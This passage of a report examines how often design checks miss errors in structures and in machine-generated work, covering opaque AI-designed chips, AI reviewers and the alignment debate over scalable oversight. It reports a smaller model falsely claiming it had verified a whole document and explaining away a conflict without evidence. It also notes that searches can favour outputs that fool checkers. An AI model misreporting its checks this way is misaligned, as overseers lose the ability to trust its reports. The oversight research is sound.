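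Without any checks, 78% of the designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and the supervisor's check raised it to 89%. Self-checking therefore corrected about a third of the faulty designs (7 out of 22), and the supervisor's check corrected about a quarter of those that remained (4 out of 15).

The supervisor had a much larger effect on safety than these shares suggest. With an experienced designer, supervision reduced the probability of failure from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000 for a single beam, and from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000 for a beam in a continuous frame. De Haan's earlier thesis, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), put the improvement at a factor of 2.4 to 4.0. The supervisor rarely noticed small errors but caught nearly all the designs with far too little steel, which accounted for most of the risk. A detection rate that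 counts every error equally would therefore understate how much this kind of check improves safety.

De Haan and colleagues warn that the error rates they used are "quite subjective" and that the results are useful only for comparing one design process with another. They took the rates from a method for industrial operators and halved them after comparing them with Stewart's figures. The two simulations are therefore not independent, and their agreement that around 90% of designs are error-free after self-checking adds little support for that figure.

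Stewart and Melchers had tried to measure the three kinds of check more directly, with surveys. They modeled the effectiveness of each kind mathematically as a function of the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. They called their data limited and their results preliminary, but their approach implies that a check has no fixed detection rate. The same reviewer will find more errors with a week than with a day, and will find a large error more easily than a small one.

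### Better measurements from spreadsheets and software

A spreadsheet resembles a set of design calculations because its cells depend on one another, and an error in one carries through to the final result. Researchers can have people build a spreadsheet for a problem with a known answer, so they know how many errors it contains and can count how many an inspector finds. They cannot do this with real structural drawings because nobody knows how many errors the drawings contain.

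*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), a review of 15 years of research, found that people who inspected a spreadsheet alone, cell by cell, caught about half of the errors. Experienced developers did no better. Teams of programmers who went through a program line by line caught about 80%. Detection rates approached 90% only for simple typing and pointing errors in short formulas, and were far lower for logic errors and omissions.

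Most of these experiments used *seeded* errors, planted by the researchers. These can mislead, because people tend to plant errors that come easily to mind, while real errors are often harder to anticipate. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) instead used 97 errors that students had made by accident while building 44 spreadsheets from a written description of a company's finances.

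Other students each inspected one of these spreadsheets without knowing whether it contained an error. They found 56% of the errors, close to the rate for planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko separated planning errors, in which the author had the wrong idea, from execution errors, in which the author had the right idea but typed it incorrectly. The inspectors found 69% of the execution errors but only 48% of the planning errors, which made up 84% of all errors.

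Two programs that mark suspicious spreadsheet cells did much worse. Five students who already knew where the errors were ran both programs, judged whether the marks would have helped an inspector, and found 5 useful marks out of 970 opportunities. In earlier studies, programs of this kind had found as many as 84% of planted errors. Such programs detect nothing unusual in a formula that correctly carries out a wrong idea, just as the software that selected locations for checking on Sleipner A detected nothing unusual at the ends of the tricell walls.

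A study of 50 spreadsheets from real businesses seems to contradict this, because automated tools accounted for about 80% of the errors found. But that figure leaves out any errors that nobody found. Aurigemma and Panko suspected that the inspectors, who spent an average of just over three hours on each spreadsheet and did not talk to its author, had missed many planning errors. A design office could make the same mistake if it took the number of corrections its reviewers make as proof that they work well.

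Software firms have responded to these findings by making inspection slow and repetitive. In the usual method, a team that already knows the program and its purpose examines only about 100 statements in a session of no more than two hours. One round of inspection finds 60% to 80% of the errors, and firms inspect at several stages. Testing and inspection take 30% to 40% of the development effort. Inspectors find fewer errors when they hurry, so a client who bargains down the fee for a review, as FIGG did for the Miami footbridge, may reduce the share of errors it catches.

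Panko described an experiment that is relevant to self-checks. People estimated the chance that they had made an error in their own spreadsheet, and the median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the participants had made one. Panko also dismissed a common overview check, which is to look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. He compared it to drinking whiskey for a cold, a popular cure that doesn't work.

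This seems to conflict with the simulations, in which judging whether a result was reasonable removed most of the dangerous errors. The difference is probably that the simulated supervisor knew roughly how much steel the beam should have, whereas someone looking at a column of financial projections may have no idea what the total should be. A structural engineer reviewing an ordinary beam is closer to the simulated supervisor, but one reviewing a unique structure, such as the Miami footbridge or the Citicorp frame, has less experience to draw on.

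The inspectors in the spreadsheet experiments were often students, and worked on small problems without professional responsibility for the result. Engineers may do better, but they also face a harder search, since a set of drawings is much larger than these spreadsheets and the error may be a missing part. It seems reasonable to assume that one careful checker catches about half of the errors, but this is not a measured rate.

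### Do two checks nearly remove the risk?

A structure normally goes through more than one check, so a modest detection rate for each might not matter. If each check catches 80% of the errors that reach it, the first leaves 20% of the original errors, the second leaves 4%, and a third would leave less than 1%.

This multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose neither check can detect a tenth of all errors, perhaps because both reviewers trust the same wrong assumption. Each check still catches 80% of all errors, so out of every 100 it must catch 80 of the 90 detectable ones and miss one in nine. If the checks are independent for those 90, both miss one-ninth of one-ninth of them, or about 1. Adding the 10 undetectable errors gives 11 in every 100, almost three times as many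 as before.

In general, if b is the share of errors that no check can see and d is the detection rate of each check, the share left after n checks is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − d / (1 − b))ⁿ

The table uses d = 80% and b = 10%.

| Number of checks | Errors left if the checks are independent | Errors left if a tenth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
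| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

After one check, the results look the same whether or not reviewers share a blind spot, so measuring each reviewer's performance alone would not reveal common-cause misses. With a shared blind spot, the third and fourth checks catch almost no further errors. A weaker check of a different kind helps more. If the first check catches 80% of errors and the second catches only half, but misses errors independently of the first, 10% of errors remain. That is slightly less than what remains after two 80% checks with a shared blind spot.

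The figure of one tenth is only an illustration, and no one has measured the true share for structural design. The calculation also assumes that errors arise independently of the checks, which may not be true of designs selected by a search (see "What this record implies for designs that reviewers cannot understand").

### How checkers lose their independence

People who work together sometimes check less independently as a result. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) described the checks at a British nuclear operator that had hired their consultancy to review them. Staff had come to treat two-person checks as routine and paid them little attention. Some relied on the other person to spot errors, and some were reluctant to challenge a more senior colleague. Sometimes the person who had done the work told the checker what to expect. Watson and Sides recommend that the checker work at a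 different time and place and use different sources of information.

Watson and Sides also point out that industries trust such checks on little evidence. Hospitals often require two people to check a medicine before giving it to a patient, but a 2012 systematic review found too little evidence to say whether this reduces errors. They also mention cases in which one person did better than two. As consultants, Watson and Sides have something to gain from doubts about existing checks, but the medical review supports their point.

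Unlike a shared blind spot, relying on a colleague to find errors lowers the detection rates themselves. If a designer who expects a careful reviewer catches only 60% of the errors instead of 80%, and the reviewer still catches 80% of the rest, 8% of the errors remain instead of 4%. The Hyatt walkways were close to an extreme case, because the engineer and the fabricator each left the calculation to the other.

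Two checks can also fail together because they share a definition. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, gives an unusually complete account of such a failure in his own work comparing two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in orbit. One question was how many objects had left orbit according to one catalogue but not the other. Two programs calculated the answer, one directly from the catalogue files and the other by querying a database built from them. They agreed on this count and six others.

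Three of the seven counts were wrong. The programs reported 932 contradictions between the catalogues, but the true figure was about 220. Both programs used the same list of status codes for objects no longer in orbit and assumed that an object with any other code was still in orbit. Some of those other codes did not indicate an object's current location. For example, when Gemini 8 docked with another vehicle in 1966, one catalogue ended its entry with the code for docking, while the other recorded its later landing. Both entries were correct, but the programs counted them as a contradiction.

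Rovai found the error by reading the catalogue's explanation of its codes. His first correction, 261, was also wrong, because he had misunderstood two more codes. He reached 220 after a closer reading and with a file he had not used before.

He then tested whether language models would have done better. He showed three of them the faulty program and asked for a second way to calculate the count. In some trials he asked for an independent method, in some he also forbade the models to share code with the original, and in some he supplied the catalogue's definitions. Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 gave the same wrong answer of 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. Only one program would have exposed the error. The experiment covered one task and three models from the same developer, and the models couldn't look anything up.

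The result agrees with older research on software. As Rovai notes, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programs written separately to do the same job do not fail independently. Theoretical work from the same decade explained this by the fact that an input that is hard for one programmer tends to be hard for others. A similar effect seems likely in structural design, where an unusual joint would be hard for both the designer and the reviewer.

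The British rules for road bridges have a similar weak point. The designer and the checker build separate models, but both follow one agreed statement of loads and methods, so comparing their results would not reveal an error in that statement. Someone needs to check it against its sources, such as the site, the building code and the client's plans for the structure.

### Why collapses stay rare

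The third quantity in the formula at the start of this section, the share of missed errors that bring a structure down, must be small, because engineers make errors often and checks miss a good share of them, yet buildings rarely fall down. One estimate puts the number of building mistakes in the Netherlands at 20,000 a year, though not all of them lead to failure. The newspaper reports that Terwel and colleagues collected included 43 deaths in 17 years, or between two and three a year.

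Terwel (2014) described an apparent paradox in his doctoral thesis, *Structural Safety*. Human error causes about 90% of structural failures, and the calculations behind the European building code leave it out, yet the risk to people in their homes stays within the limits regulators accept. He explained this partly by noting that structures are often stronger than calculated because they contain spare load paths. Structures also tend to sag or crack before they fail, which gives people time to act.

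The safety margin also absorbs errors. The rod in the report's opening example carried 30 kilonewtons, and the code required a capacity of 1.6 times the expected demand. If the designer underestimates the force by 30%, at 21 kilonewtons, and provides exactly 1.6 times that, the rod will have a capacity of 33.6 kilonewtons, enough to carry the real load. If the designer underestimates the force by half, the capacity will be only 24 kilonewtons and the rod will break. This margin covers underestimates of up to 37.5% under the expected load. The designers of Sleipner A and the Miami footbridge worked with little more than half of the true force, so their errors were too large for an ordinary margin.

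Stewart's simulated beams show the same pattern. A beam designed without error had about a 0.1% probability of failure, and one with a single uncorrected error had about 4.5%. An error made failure roughly 50 times more likely, but more than 95% of the beams with one error would still have stood. Many errors were small, and some made the beam stronger than it needed to be. Even so, the 7% of designs that contained errors accounted for about four-fifths of the total probability of failure.

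The surrounding structure can also help prevent failure. In simulations by de Haan and colleagues, a beam in a frame was roughly three to five times less likely to fail than a similar beam on its own, because a frame can pass load from a weak section to a stronger one. The simulations left out some of the ways a real building redistributes load, so the benefit may be greater in practice. The Miami footbridge could not redistribute load like this.

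Checks are still necessary, because an error that uses up the safety margin leaves the structure exposed to heavy crowds, strong winds and weak materials. Terwel cautions that no rare disaster with many victims occurred in the years he studied, and that a single one could change the figures.

Warning signs don't prevent a collapse unless someone acts on them. In 2003, five balconies of a new block of flats in Maastricht fell and killed two people. The balconies rested on steel columns, the lowest of which stood on a small concrete ridge at the edge of the bottom slab. The builders had made that slab thinner to save money, leaving the ridge without proper support. They noticed cracks during construction and added a steel support, but the ridge gave way a few months after the building was finished. A Dutch criminal court fined the engineer of record €22,500 because nobody had adequately checked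 the ridge or investigated further when the cracks appeared.

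## What this record implies for designs that reviewers cannot understand

Any structural engineer could have followed the drawings of the Hyatt walkways or the Miami footbridge, yet the checks missed fatal flaws in both. A natural argument extends this record to opaque designs, such as a frame whose shape a computer search has chosen for reasons nobody can state:

1. Reviewers miss serious flaws in designs they can follow.
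2. They follow opaque designs less well.
3. So they will miss more of the flaws in opaque designs.

The collapses establish the first statement, but not how often it holds. The second is nearly true by definition. Sleipner A's design was already partly opaque to its reviewers, who saw only selected printouts, and the missing steel appeared as a zero in a list. The third statement also assumes that reviewers catch flaws by understanding the design, which the cases only partly support.

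### Misses that understanding would not have prevented

The Hyatt's engineers knew how a beam hangs from a rod, but nobody calculated the joint because each firm thought the other had done it. Louis Berger's engineer said he knew that the footbridge's joints needed analysis, but he did not analyze them. The designers of the I-35W bridge calculated the shear in the gusset plates of its smaller trusses, but apparently not in those of the main trusses. In these three cases nobody examined the faulty part, so a clearer design would not have helped.

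Finding the errors in the Hartford roof and the Citicorp tower required insight into the design. A reviewer of the Hartford roof had to notice that the small bars along the edges lay in the wrong plane to hold the upper bars sideways. On the Citicorp tower, someone had to see that a corner wind, which pushes on two faces at once, could add to the force in some of the braces, and that a modest rise in wind force can multiply the pull on the bolts. Sleipner A is an intermediate case. Calculating half the water load on a wall would have exposed the error without any insight into the design, but the engineers needed some reason to doubt the software at that spot.

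A check finds a flaw only if someone examines the faulty part and recognises the fault. As an invented example, suppose reviewers of an ordinary design examine 60% of its faulty parts and recognise the fault in 90% of those. They find 54% of the flaws, and most of the flaws they miss are in parts they didn't examine. If the design were so hard to understand that it halved their chance of recognising a fault, they would find 27%.

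| Share of flaws found | Reviewers examine 60% of faulty parts | Reviewers examine all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design (90% recognised) | 54% | 90% |
| Opaque design (45% recognised) | 27% | 45% |

A rule requiring reviewers to examine every part, like the one the NTSB recommended for joints after the Miami collapse, helps much more with an ordinary design than with an opaque one. The opaque design is worse in both columns, so the argument still holds. Its strength depends on how much reviewers need to understand a design to recognise its faults.

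Some calculations hardly depend on whether the reviewer understands the design, because the forces on any piece of a structure at rest must balance, whoever or whatever chose its shape. A reviewer can draw an imaginary cut through a strange frame, add up the weight above it and compare the total with what the members crossing the cut can carry. This will expose a frame that is far too weak overall, but it won't show how the members share the load, which is what went wrong in the hollow concrete beam whose middle wall took 40% of the load instead of a third.

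The record contains little evidence that reviewers are more careful with unfamiliar designs, although they might be, because they could not rely on beliefs such as "joints are stronger than members". The NTSB found no other bridge like the Miami footbridge, yet the footbridge's peer reviewer still left the joints out of its review.

Machine generation may even reduce scrutiny, because software can produce designs faster than people can examine them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing the output of artificial intelligence (AI) in fields where errors are costly, argues that reviewers keep approving work even when they have more than they can handle. Some pass or reject work in batches with little examination, and others judge it by the reputation of whoever submitted it. Florida's transportation department did something similar with the footbridge when it accepted a certificate from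 a firm it wrongly believed was qualified.

### How a search finds the flaws that checks miss

Design software often generates many candidates, scores each one by a measure such as weight or cost, and keeps the best that passes its checks. This kind of search can put more flawed designs into use even if each check works as well as before.

Suppose 10% of candidate designs have a serious flaw and the check catches 80% of those. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are flawed, and the check passes 20 of them and all 900 sound ones. A design picked at random from the 920 that pass has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

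Now suppose the software generates 100 candidates and keeps the best-scoring one that passes, and that a flawed design which slips through always scores higher than a sound one. The choice is then sound only if no candidate is both flawed and missed. Each candidate has a 2% chance of being both, so

chance that the choice is flawed = 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.20)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

| Candidates generated | Choice flawed if the check catches 80% | Choice flawed if the check catches 99% |
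|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

To bring the risk from 100 candidates back to about 2%, the check would have to catch 99.8% of flaws. Adding a second check that works as well as the first and misses errors independently would lower the chance of a flawed choice among the 100 candidates only to 33%. Without the search, the same two checks would leave about a 0.4% chance of a flawed design.

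Flawed designs can score higher because strength adds cost and weight. If a check overlooks a force, a design without the steel to resist that force is lighter than one with it, so a search for the lightest design will favour the flawed one. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Human designers did the same thing more slowly at Hartford, where they trimmed each bar to little more than the computer analysis required, and on Sleipner A, where they decided against requiring a minimum amount of steel at every level because the analysis did not show a need for it.

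The assumption that flawed designs always win is extreme. If the score were unrelated to the flaws, the chance of choosing a flawed design would stay near 2%. If a flawed design that passed were ten times as likely to win as a sound one, that chance would be about 17%. I know of no measurement for structural software that would establish the real number.

The same worry came up in a debate about *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. A commenter on the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected to letting AI systems do alignment research, because selecting work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer. Someone replied that the size of this problem was very unclear.

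### Radio chips that their designers cannot read

The best-known opaque designs are parts of radio chips. In December 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton University, published wireless chip designs produced with deep learning, a form of AI that learns from examples. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the software did in hours what would have taken people weeks, and its designs were more efficient than existing chips. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta described the structures as random-shaped and said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

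The approach has since attracted funding and competitors. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million programme, funded by government and industry and led by Sengupta, to automate chip design. *Alpha-RF* (2026) describes software that designs radio filters in seconds instead of hours, with results that match or beat those of experienced engineers. Its developers saw signs of expert-like intuition in the designs, so a machine-made design need not be strange. Engineers may even be able to choose how conventional a design is, since *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a conference paper by Sengupta on amplifiers whose style the designer can set anywhere from classical to non-intuitive.

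Sengupta's own group has now tested whether a machine can explain such designs. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) studied the metal shapes that guide radio signals around a chip. Software divides a small square into a grid of, say, 18 by 18 tiles and tries different arrangements of metal and empty tiles until one meets the target in simulation. The result looks like a QR code. Zhou and Sengupta write that when such a design fails, engineers have no established method for finding out why.

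Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, worked from 22 layouts given as plain text, without a calculator or simulator. It had to trace the connections, describe an ordinary circuit that would behave like the layout, and predict the layout's response at five frequencies. It traced the connections correctly in all 22, apart from missing one isolated tile. Its predicted responses had about the right shape, but for the machine-generated layouts they were about 16% too low in frequency. It guessed a layout's intended frequency to within 15% in only three of eight cases. Most of the error came from the circuit it inferred, not from its arithmetic, so an engineer could have read a clear and plausible explanation with wrong numbers.

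Zhou and Sengupta then asked the model to repair seven layouts that missed their specifications. For each layout, it could change at most 12 tiles and run five simulations.

| Repair of seven failing layouts | Improved | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before any simulation of its own changes | 7 | 2 |
| After up to five simulations | 7 | 5 |

In one layout, the model identified a block of metal connected only to the ground. It moved two tiles to join the block to the signal path and predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels. The simulation gave 0.46. That looks like insight into how the part works, but the experiment did not compare the model's repairs with random changes given the same simulation budget, so we can't tell how much of the success came from reading the layouts rather than from trial and error. Zhou and Sengupta also ran each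 repair only once, with one model and one chip technology.

The experiment weakens the second step of the argument, because people may be able to read a design with help even if they can't read it alone. It also shows why opacity matters less for a chip than for a bridge. A bridge usually gets its first full test on the day it opens, but an engineer can simulate one of these chip parts in a few minutes, then make the chip and measure it before anyone depends on it. In three of the seven repairs, more simulations turned a failed first attempt into a success.

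### What happens when people and machines check AI work

Most measurements of how well reviewers check machine-made work come from text, code and data, where the right answer is easier to establish. One of them is directly relevant to the difference between reading a design and recalculating it.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write analyses of company filings and legal documents. A second model must then reach the same conclusions from the same quoted evidence without seeing the first analysis, and a third compares the two. This is equivalent to an independent detailed check, and it exposed 133 defects, which the system then repaired.

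The researchers tested what a simpler check would have caught by giving the unrepaired analyses and their evidence to an inspector, a model told to look for mistakes. A second inspector read the first one's report and looked again. Together they found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. In the other 11%, they questioned the right item for the wrong reason. For 29 of the 42 defects they missed, the repair had changed the main conclusion.

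The inspectors usually noticed missing evidence and wrong numbers. They did worst with analyses that were internally consistent when the same evidence also supported another reasonable answer. They missed the problem in 16 of 28 such analyses. An inspector who finds every step of the reasoning sound has no reason to stop. An engineer checking a tidy set of calculations that leaves out a joint faces the same difficulty.

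The comparison's design favours reproduction, because reproduction had found all 133 defects. The inspectors might have caught others that it missed, and language models judged whether the inspectors had succeeded. Reproduction can also miss errors. In one banking example, the second model reached the same answer as the first because both worked from the same selected evidence, but a permitted source outside that selection supported a different answer.

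In a separate trial, the researchers had a model write 50 analyses in one pass, without any of these safeguards. A later check found defects in 16 of them, compared with 4 of 50 from the full system. Reading the analyses against their sources revealed the defects in 12 of the 16, but finding the defects in the other four required reproducing the analyses.

Reproducing the calculations matters for opaque designs because reviewers can do it without knowing the designer's reasons. An engineer can calculate the forces in a machine-made frame from its drawings and compare them with its strength without learning why the software put a member there. The engineer still needs a list of the ways the frame could fail, and for a conventional design, much of that list comes from similar structures.

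Asking the software to explain its design can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about documents were correct. Some received AI-written explanations, some received relevant passages from the document, and some had only the document. Both aids made people faster, but the explanations also made them trust the answers more, so they caught fewer of the wrong ones. The passages did not have this effect. For a structure, the equivalent of a passage might be the force and the steel area at a joint, and the explanation would be a fluent account of why the joint is safe.

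Programmers have the most experience with machine-made designs. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that people still check the output of coding software by hand, which is tedious, and that automatic tests scale poorly. One reason for checking, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific work, is that generated code can run without errors and still carry out the wrong method. Similarly, the fact that a structure stands on an ordinary day is only weak evidence that its design is sound.

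### Is checking easier than making?

If checking a design is much easier than producing one, people can safely hand design work to machines they don't fully understand. AI researchers have argued for years about whether checking is that much easier, because they hope to use AI systems for work that people would only review.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Leike (2023) argued that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. A spectator can tell who is winning a match without being able to play, and a customer can choose a phone without being able to build one. Similarly, a programmer can confirm a bug that someone points out far more easily than find it unaided. Leike therefore proposed using AI assistants to point out flaws. In an experiment he described, people who read a model's criticisms of a summary found more flaws in the summary than people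 who did not.

He conceded exceptions, such as codes that are easier to write than to break. He also said it was unsolved how people could know when to trust the assistant once it works on tasks too hard for them to check.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took the opposite side in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His example was a computer program that must eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, but mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. He argued that people believe checking is easier because they think of problems chosen for being easy to check.

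Paul Christiano, who shares Leike's view, answered that the example concerned awkward cases that a customer can refuse. Someone who asks for a program that stops and gets one they can't understand can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He also pointed out that in ordinary life people review papers more easily than they write them, and often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

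Wentworth replied that reviewers find papers easy to review only because nobody expects them to catch everything. If missing one error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Checking is hardest when something searches for cases that will fool the checker, since the checker must then judge every case correctly. Christiano accepted that verifying the security of any software someone might submit is harder than writing secure software. But he thought delegation required less, because a helper only has to point out a specific flaw, which a person can usually confirm.

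Most of the structural cases fit Christiano's claim about confirming flaws. Once someone says "the nut now carries both walkways" or "compare the force in member 11 with the steel at its foot", an engineer can check it in minutes. The cases also fit Wentworth's complaint, because nobody with the authority to act knew to look there. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that confirming a particular problem is easy, while confirming that no problems exist is hard. A reviewer who signs a certificate is doing something closer to the second.

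Christiano asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out, and the Citicorp tower comes close to being one. LeMessurier named a specific danger in 1978, and engineers still can't say how weak the original bolts were. Secrecy explains some of the delay, but the claim was also difficult to test.

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that most goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he can't easily notice, because he doesn't know what to pay attention to. He expected delegated work to have the same kind of hidden faults. One reader replied that Christiano claims only that checking something is easier than making something equally complicated, and that a person with a mediocre refrigerator has still gained by not having to build one.

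Another reader suggested that checking can still be the harder job because people who make things stay within the methods they understand, while people who check things must deal with whatever they are given. I think this is the strongest reason to expect trouble with opaque designs. A human engineer normally chooses a form that other engineers know how to check, but an automated search won't favor such forms unless somebody builds that preference into it.

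A third reader divided work that is hard to check into two kinds. With the first kind, reviewers know they are unsure, so they can reject the work or ask for a simpler version, as Christiano proposed. The second kind is dangerous because reviewers feel sure about it but have misjudged it, as engineers did with the Hartford braces and the I-35W plates. An obviously baffling design might be safer in this respect than one that looks familiar but works differently.

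Later writers have tended to accept that the difficulty of checking work depends on the task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares sudoku, where anyone can check a solution in seconds, with tasks that are harder to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, argues that oversight is easy wherever an easy check exists. Elsewhere, oversight takes at least as much skill as doing the work, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Deciding whether a calculation uses the right model takes that much skill, and it is the decision that went wrong at Hartford.

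In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic than before about controlling current AI systems, largely because people can still read and understand what those systems produce. He wrote that many present methods would no longer work in the same way once people could not do so, and he called that problem unsolved.

### Tests, margins and AI reviewers

Reviewers of opaque designs have other protections, and some of them do not depend on understanding at all.

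**Physical tests.** The submersion test on Sleipner A exposed a flaw that every review had missed. A good test of an opaque structure would likewise load it beyond what it must withstand in service. But tests cover only the loads someone applies. The Hyatt walkways stood for a year before they collapsed, and the Hartford roof survived several winters before a snowstorm brought it down.

An engineer who understands how a beam works can use one test to predict its behavior under many other loads, but someone who doesn't understand a structure has to rely on repeated tests. If n tests chosen at random from the conditions of real use produce no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that a design fails less than once in 1,000 uses would therefore take about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is possible for a chip maker but not for the builder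 of a single bridge. Tests on copies of the critical joints cost far less, as the engineers of the second Sleipner base found, provided somebody knows which joints are critical.

Wider margins cover larger underestimates of demand. The code in the earlier rod example required a capacity of 1.6 times the expected demand, which covers an underestimate of up to 37.5%. In general, a margin of m covers an underestimate of up to 1 − 1/m.

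| Safety margin | Largest underestimate of the force that it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

The analyses of the Miami footbridge and Sleipner A calculated a little over half of the true force, so a margin of 2 would have been just enough to cover those errors on its own. Some Hartford bars would have needed a margin of about 10. A larger margin would not have helped at the Hyatt, because nobody calculated a force to apply it to. Extra strength also adds weight, and the Sleipner base could take little extra weight because it had to float.

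An automated search also erodes safety margins, because it removes material wherever the model shows spare strength. Fixed rules resist this better. If a rule requires some steel through every concrete wall, whatever the calculations show, the search can't remove it. But such a rule protects only against kinds of failure that engineers already know about, and it reduces the savings that made the machine's design attractive.

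An AI reviewer can examine every joint, however repetitive the work, which would help most with errors that were missed because nobody looked. Zhou and Sengupta's work suggests that it can also supply some of the insight that review requires. But it can fail in the same ways as human reviewers.

Chen and colleagues tested this by having a smaller language model, Qwen3.8-27B, redo 81 steps of one of their analyses. Its work was usable without changes in 27 steps, compared with 57 in the original run. In one step it read about 20,000 of a document's 25,000 characters and reported that the text matched its source exactly, much as the Hyatt's engineers reported a walkway check they had not made. In another it found two conflicting dates, attributed the conflict to an upload delay without evidence, and passed the work. The Hartford engineers similarly explained away a sagging roof.

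AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the software that made the design. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model checking its own output can't detect errors it makes consistently. In Rovai's satellite experiment, described earlier, 72 of 75 programs written as second opinions repeated the original mistake. A reader of Leike's essay worried that closely related models doing research would not make the independent mistakes that let human scientists correct one another. Using a different company's model might reduce the overlap but may not eliminate it.

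*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* also argues that even a perfect AI checker would leave open who understands the work and accepts responsibility for it. Building law gives that role to the engineer of record, who must seal the drawings. An engineer who seals an opaque design takes responsibility for something they can't explain.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Mathematicians have a method that seems to avoid this problem. They can write a proof in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and have a small program check every step. A reader who trusts the program can accept the result without following the argument. OpenAI published proofs of this kind with mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. Software might also be able to prove that a bridge is safe when reviewers cannot understand its design.

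A program's check of such a proof would not be affected by fatigue or trust in a colleague, as a review can be. The check would fail if a calculation were missing, whereas Louis Berger could certify a design without checking its joints. Anyone could run the check again. For everything it covers, a proof would prevent errors from being missed because nobody checked for them.

What it covers is the *specification*, the exact statement to be proved. For a structure, a simple specification might be:

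m × D(i, w) ≤ C(i), for every part i on the list of parts and every load w on the list of loads

Here D(i, w) is the demand on part i under load w, C(i) is the part's capacity and m is the safety margin. The checking program confirms that the inequality follows from the lists and formulas it receives, but it cannot confirm that they describe the real structure. Each of these inputs was wrong in at least one of the earlier cases.

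| What the proof takes for granted | A case in which it was wrong |
|---|---|
| The list of loads is complete | The Citicorp team approved the bolts for face winds only |
| The list of parts is complete | Minnesota's load ratings left out the I-35W gusset plates |
| The formula for demand is right | The Sleipner analysis found about half the shear at the ends of the walls |
| The formula for capacity is right | The Hartford engineers assumed braces that did not hold the bars sideways |
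| The builders follow the design | The concrete in the Bangkok tower was weaker than required |

The Hyatt rods show how a true theorem can mislead. It is true that the two-rod design puts the same forces on the rods and the roof as the one-rod design, and a machine could check a proof of this instantly. Duncan told his technician much the same thing. But the theorem does not cover the nut under the fourth-floor beam, where the two-rod design doubled the load.

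Mathematics avoids most of this because its objects have no properties beyond those in their definitions, whereas a building can rust or meet wind from an unexpected direction. Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. In engineering, writing that statement is a large job. Wentworth argues that, for software he might buy from a contractor, expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the program, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

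Software that searches many candidate designs can also choose a flawed one that passes a proof. Suppose again that 10% of candidates have a serious flaw, and that a proof catches every flaw the specification covers, but the specification misses one in ten. Then 1% of all candidates are flawed and pass. If the software generates 100 candidates and the flawed ones score highest, it will choose a flawed design about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

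The specification is nevertheless much shorter than the design, and people can read it. Reviewers who can't follow a machine-made frame could still argue about its list of loads, ask why a formula applies and compare the list of parts with the drawings. For familiar kinds of structure they would have decades of failures to draw on, and the I-35W collapse is a reason to put gusset plates on the list. But if a search produces a new kind of structure, it may also fail in a new way. In 1940, an engineer writing a specification for the Tacoma Narrows bridge could have listed the traffic, the weight and the steady push of the wind, and a correct proof would have covered all three, but the bridge fell because of an oscillation that designers did not yet know how to calculate.
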